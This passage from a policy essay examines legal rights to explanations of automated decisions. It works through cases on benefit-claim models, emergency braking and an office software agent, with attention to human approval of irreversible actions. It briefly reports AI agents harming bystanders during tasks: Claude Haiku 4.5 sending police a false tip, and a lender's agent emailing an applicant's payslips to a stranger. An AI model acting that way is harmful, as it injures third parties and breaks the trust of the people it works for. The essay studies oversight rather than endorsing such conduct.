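| UK rules on automated decisions | Explain or say why not | Exemptions in data protection law | In force since February 2026 |
| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | Outright ban in form, but short reasons are enough | None | In force |
| California's privacy regulations | Explain or say why not | Trade secrets and security | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |
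| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Between disclosure and "explain or say why not" | The law does not require full reasons | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Decisions that a person only signs

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a deployer might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. EU regulators say in their guidelines that token approval does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic.

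The UK Act now refers to "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that includes. California's more detailed definition requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But a rejected applicant cannot find out whether her reviewer met either standard, because only the deployer knows how its reviewers work.

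US credit law avoids this problem by also covering decisions in which people play a real part, as Article 86 eventually will. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which governments had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, does the same for workers such as delivery riders. According to Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, its provisions on human review cover decisions that automated systems take or merely support. The directive also bans autonomous decisions to suspend or close a worker's account by requiring a human to make them, though the human may still rely on an opaque system. Ponce Del Castillo warns that cutting back the GDPR could make it harder for workers to get the information they need to use these rights.

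### Decisions about nobody in particular

Most of these rights belong to an identifiable person who can show that a decision was about her. If software sends extra police patrols to one street, everyone who lives there may feel the effects, but the software has made no decision about any of them individually. The same is true of software that tells a bank which branches to close. The people affected can't use Article 15 or Article 86 to find out why, because both require a decision that someone was personally subject to.

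The EU has partly filled this gap for online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires them to publish, by default, the main criteria their recommendation systems use. When they remove or demote a post, they must also give the user a statement of reasons, including whether software made the decision. A user can therefore learn why a platform removed her post, but the public gets only an outline of the ranking system, which Lazar thinks is more urgent to explain.

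The SyRI case shows another way to challenge a whole system. Civil society groups brought it without having to find a claimant whom the program had wrongly flagged. But the judges could apply a privacy right because SyRI processed personal data. A system that used only statistics about neighbourhoods might not have been open to that challenge. The Commission's Digital Omnibus could have excluded more systems by narrowing the definition of personal data. Society for Computers & Law reports that the Council's October position keeps the current definition but adds a provision on when someone is still identifiable after a company has replaced her name with a code.

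### Bystanders harmed by an agent

Laws about automated decisions are a poor fit for actions that an agent takes in the course of a task and that harm someone outside it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not deciding anyone's application when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and neither was the lender's agent in the earlier example when it emailed an applicant's payslips to a stranger.

If the payslips belonged to a European, the lender would normally have to report the leak to the data protection authority and, if the risk to her was high, to her as well. It would have to describe what happened and the likely consequences, but the breach rules do not require it to tell her why the agent chose that recipient. The AI Act's high-risk rules may not require an explanation either, since they depend largely on a system's intended use. A general office assistant is not on the Annex III list, even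 if one of its tasks goes badly wrong.

A new EU law on defective products gives some victims a better chance of finding out what went wrong. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but to do so it has to produce evidence that the victim could not have obtained alone.

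This covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would help someone run over by a driverless car. It does not cover purely financial losses, or data that is leaked but not lost. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, with similar rules on evidence for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Someone can still sue under the GDPR or ordinary national law if an agent leaks their payslips or gives their name to the police, but they may have to start the lawsuit before they can see the agent's log.

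## Three decisions worked through

Some decisions make it harder than others for a deployer to prove that its opaque system deserves an exception. The three deployers here are a benefits agency choosing a model, a carmaker designing emergency brakes and an office that gives a software agent access to its email and files. Figures without a source are invented.

### Deciding benefit claims

An agency decides 100,000 claims a year. It has tested two models on past claims whose right answers it knows. The opaque model gets 4,000 of 100,000 wrong, and the interpretable model gets 4,600 wrong.

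The presumption clearly applies because the agency enforces legal rules on people who can't take their claims elsewhere. The agency owes each claimant the facts that decided her claim, the data it used and a way to appeal. A tribunal needs the stored record of the decision, and the public needs the rules and the error rates.

The agency applies for an exception because the opaque model is more accurate, and chance is very unlikely to explain its lead. If the agency tested both models on the same 100,000 claims, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 420 to 780 fewer errors for the opaque model, even if the two models never made the same mistake.

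But appeals correct some errors, and what matters to claimants is how many remain. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman argues that opaque systems make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose that appeals correct 10% of errors when claimants get no reasons and 30% when they do. The errors that remain are then:

- opaque model: 4,000 × 0.9 = 3,600
- interpretable model: 4,600 × 0.7 = 3,220

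The less accurate model leaves 380 fewer people with a wrong decision. The two models tie if appeals correct a share c of the interpretable model's errors such that

4,600 × (1 − c) = 3,600

which gives c = 1 − 3,600/4,600, or about 21.7%. At 30% the agency has no case for an exception on these numbers. At 15%, the interpretable model would leave 3,910 errors and the opaque model would be better by 310.

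### How many mistakes appeals correct

Real figures help less than one might hope. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people with long-term disabilities. Claimants who dispute a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it, and can then appeal to a tribunal. The table uses DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) for decisions made from 2021 to 2025. The Medicare figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and concern requests to approve treatment in advance. (Medicare Advantage is the version of Medicare that private insurers run.)

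| Challenge | Decisions challenged | Challenges that succeeded | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP, reconsideration | 20% | 16% | About 3% |
| PIP, tribunal hearing | 7% | 65% of those heard | 3% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | About 9% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | About 2% |

The PIP percentages are shares of all initial decisions, and the Medicare percentages are shares of refusals. People made or reviewed many of these decisions, so these are not rates for autonomous systems.

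None of them is the correction rate the agency needs, because nobody knows how many of the unchallenged decisions were wrong. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 9% of their refusals. If every refusal had been wrong, they would have corrected 9% of their errors. If only a quarter had been wrong, and every reversal was right, they would have corrected 37%. The data therefore fit both invented rates. KFF also notes that some appeals may have succeeded only because the doctor supplied a missing document.

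Appeals can have a high success rate even when few wrong decisions are corrected. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan's automated system flagged 53,633 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. The state's auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, but also that many people had never received notice of the finding against them (Michigan Public, 2016), so they could hardly have appealed. The state learned how bad the system was by re-examining cases itself. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93% of the findings the state checked were wrong.

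The agency later began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. It overturned 6,872 (47.5%) of the first 14,454, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information, much as Robodebt averaged annual income.

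Appeals also miss most errors in a claimant's favour, since few people appeal against getting too much. If half of the interpretable model's 4,600 errors were overpayments, appeals would have to correct 60% of the wrongful refusals to reach 30% overall.

### Whether reasons make the difference

The case against the exception assumes that giving reasons raises the correction rate from 10% to 30%. Little direct evidence supports an effect of that size. In 2019 DWP began contacting some PIP claimants during reconsideration to collect more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. Other things may have changed too, but the rise suggests that asking claimants for evidence can lead to many more changed awards, whatever reasons they have received.

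Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain why evidence might matter more than explanations. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That looks absurd, so the model is probably wrong about somebody with an application like hers, but not necessarily about her. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision: a mistake in the data, an overlooked fact that outweighs the rest, or a different result from an equally well-supported model.

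An agency can show a claimant her data and invite more evidence even if nobody understands the model. If that raised the correction rate for the opaque model from 10% to 20%, only 3,200 errors would remain, slightly fewer than the interpretable model's 3,220, and the case for the interpretable model would be weaker. The break-even rate would rise to 30.4%. So the agency must compare the interpretable model with the opaque one plus the best letter it can honestly send.

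Delay also favours the opaque model, because it makes fewer errors in the first place. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), British social security appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average. Suppose that every error is a wrongful refusal and every correction takes that long. The interpretable model then leaves claimants without money for fewer weeks in total only if the awards last longer than about 95 weeks. (Reconsiderations are much quicker, and successful claimants usually get back payments, so this is a harsh test.)

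### Evidence the agency could collect

To measure a correction rate, the agency has to find the errors that nobody appealed. It could wait until the time for appeals has passed, then ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the first result. They should find about 460 errors in 10,000 of the interpretable model's decisions. An estimated correction rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 2,000 decisions, the margin would be over 9 points, too wide to distinguish 30% from 21.7%.

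The agency should also vary the letters at random, which is feasible on a large scale. The US Social Security Administration sent letters about employment services to roughly 44,000 people whose disability claims it had refused, and compared them with 44,000 who got no letter. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Letters to denied disability applicants about employment support programs* (2019) reports no evidence of an effect on appeals at the first two stages, and an increase of about 2 percentage points among people whom a judge had refused. That trial did not test reasons for refusal, but an agency could test them the same way. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Nevada DETR Case Study* (2024) compared four versions of an unemployment benefit letter in an online trial. The one that simply used plain language did best, and versions with extra design features or a friendlier tone did not beat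 it.

The trial must count corrected errors as well as appeals, because a persuasive letter could reduce appeals and look like a success. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns against explanations designed to discourage people from appealing. The agency should also record where challenges fail. *Beyond Explanation* notes that, even after an explanation is given, there may be nobody to hear the challenge, no clear standard for judging it, or no correction when it is upheld.

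American insurers may soon provide a rough test. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage denials hit six year high* notes that since 1 January 2026 they have had to give specific reasons when they refuse advance approval. Researchers could compare how often refusals were reversed before and after the change, although the same rule also shortened deadlines. They would have to rely on Medicare Advantage, whose insurers already report how many refusals people appeal. Elsewhere, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), insurers have to publish only the percentage of appeals that succeed. In 2025 that was 47% for privately managed Medicaid and 43% for the federal insurance marketplace, but those percentages don't show how many refusals the insurers reversed.

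### What the agency should do

The invented figures do not prove the agency's case for an exception, so the agency should use the interpretable model. The same would be true if it had no evidence about correction rates, because it bears the burden of proof. Even favourable evidence would not be enough if the agency could not show that the opaque model applied the legal conditions for the benefit.

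The agency can still run the opaque model as a check and have staff decide any claim that one model approves and the other rejects. There would be between 600 and 8,600 such claims a year. The agency should also audit a random sample every year and publish the estimated correction rate.

Under the weaker rule of "explain or say why not", the agency could probably use the opaque model by citing its 600 fewer initial errors. Critics would then have to show that the comparison changes once appeals are counted, using data that only the agency has. A ban on opaque models would require the interpretable model even if the trial found that it left more people with wrong decisions. The most important assumption is how much a claimant gains from knowing the reasons when she already has her data and can add evidence.

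### Emergency braking

A car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead. If it brakes hard at once, it stops in 25 metres, with 15 metres to spare. If someone first spent 1.5 seconds reviewing the car's reasons, it would travel another 30 metres, leaving only 10 metres to brake, and it would hit her at about 56 km/h.

The presumption applies because mistakes can kill and are too rare for ordinary testing to reveal them all. But nobody can use an explanation during the emergency, so the carmaker owes reasons beforehand to the people who certify the car, and afterwards to investigators and anyone the car injured.

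Beforehand, the reasons take the form of tested rules of behaviour. One rule might be that on a dry road, at up to 20 metres a second, the car starts to brake within 0.2 seconds of a pedestrian entering its path. A certifier can test this without knowing how the software recognises pedestrians. There should also be rules about when the car must not brake, since a sudden stop on an empty road can cause a crash behind it. These two aims conflict. Uber used a one-second delay to prevent false alarms in its test car, and at 20 metres a second a car would travel another 20 metres in that time.

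Afterwards, investigators can use the recorded data to tell whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian, misjudged her path or had faulty brakes. Engineers can also look for near misses in the records of successful stops. If each of 100,000 cars brakes in an emergency once every five years, they will have 20,000 cases a year to examine.

New international rules for driverless cars, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, divide the work in much the same way (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Before a car goes on sale, its manufacturer must present a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the car is safe enough (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules did not set a single performance threshold that every car must pass. Manufacturers also need audited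 safety management, must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, and must monitor and report how their cars perform on real roads (UN News, 2026). The draft rules also required a data recorder (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

The carmaker would need an exception for a neural network that turned camera images directly into braking, with no intermediate steps to record, but not merely because the car brakes without waiting for a review. Independent tests could justify the exception if they showed that the network hit clearly fewer pedestrians than a system whose steps engineers can follow, and braked needlessly no more often. The carmaker should then have to limit the car to the speeds, roads and weather that the tests covered. It should also keep the camera images from every incident.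 Investigators could rerun the network on altered images, perhaps with the pedestrian's bicycle removed, to see which details affected the braking.

Under a weaker presumption, the carmaker could say that emergencies leave no time for reasons, publish a summary of its tests and disclose recordings only when someone challenged it. A ban that required reasons before every action would rule out automatic emergency braking altogether, while one that required them only afterwards would still rule out a network that nobody can interpret, even one that saves more lives. The most important assumption is that the tests resemble the roads where people will drive the car. A rule that holds in 10,000 simulated streets may still fail when someone pushes a bicycle across the road in the dark, if none of the simulations included that situation.

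### A software agent in an office

An office agent reads email, updates spreadsheets, arranges meetings and sends messages. It takes 400 actions a day, of which 12 cannot be undone, such as paying an invoice or sending a contract to a customer. If an employee took five minutes to review the reasons for each action, reviewing those 12 would take an hour, and reviewing all 400 would take over 33 hours, which is more than four people could do in a working day.

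The presumption here should apply to particular actions, not to the agent as a whole. Renaming a file has little effect on anyone, and a colleague can change the name back. But nobody can undo sending a confidential document to the wrong person once that person has read it. An explanation of an irreversible action like this is most useful while somebody can still stop it.

The agent must therefore give a supervising employee its reasons before each of the 12 actions. She also needs to see what it is about to do, including the full message and the recipient's address, because the agent could have a good reason to send a contract and still send it to the wrong customer. For the other 388 actions, a log is enough unless something goes wrong. People outside the office who are harmed by a mistake should get a correction and an account of what the agent did with their information.

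Real agents seem to take such actions less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool-use steps, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, this agent would take about three irreversible actions a day, and reviewing them would take 16 minutes. But almost half of the steps were software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version, and an agent that handles correspondence probably takes irreversible actions more often. Claude classified the steps and couldn't see the full context of each one.

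A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the steps, which Anthropic considers an overestimate. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex ones, so people were less involved where mistakes were probably harder to spot. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, also change how they supervise it as they gain experience. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

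Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. It sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the 33 hours support it. An employee who had to approve 400 actions a day would soon stop reading them. However, watching and interrupting cannot replace approval for irreversible actions, because by the time she notices a payment, the money has gone.

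The office could ask to exempt some of the 12, such as routine meeting reminders. Nobody can unsend them, but a mistaken one does little harm. The office would have to show from its log that the messages follow a fixed template and go only to people already invited. It has no good case for exempting payments, since an hour a day is tolerable.

The agent should do the rest alone only if separate software holds back irreversible actions until the employee approves them. The agent should not decide which actions are irreversible, because if it misunderstands the task when choosing an action, it may make the same mistake when classifying it. The office can also make more actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing email for ten minutes, moving deleted files to a folder that the agent cannot empty, and setting a waiting period for payments to new suppliers. Each change reduces the number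 of actions the employee must review, provided somebody is likely to notice a mistake in time.

A decision is reversible only if someone can undo the harm it caused, not just the computer entry. AAP's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* reports that an Australian system automatically cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024, although the law required a person to consider their circumstances first. An official can restart a payment with a few keystrokes, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* says that losing it was likely to have a "profound, if not catastrophic impact". By this standard, stopping someone's only income is irreversible, so a person should review the reasons first.

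Under a weaker presumption, the office could let the agent take all 400 actions alone if it gave a plausible reason, such as cost, and kept a log. A ban on any action without reviewed reasons would make the agent useless, because checking its work would take longer than doing much of it by hand. The most important assumption is that the list of irreversible actions is complete. If the list missed one in ten, about 300 irreversible actions would go ahead without review in a year of 250 working days. Some would look harmless at first. For example, overwriting a spreadsheet is reversible while a backup exists, but not after the agent has deleted the backup. The office should therefore record every time staff try and fail to undo an action, and add that action to the list.
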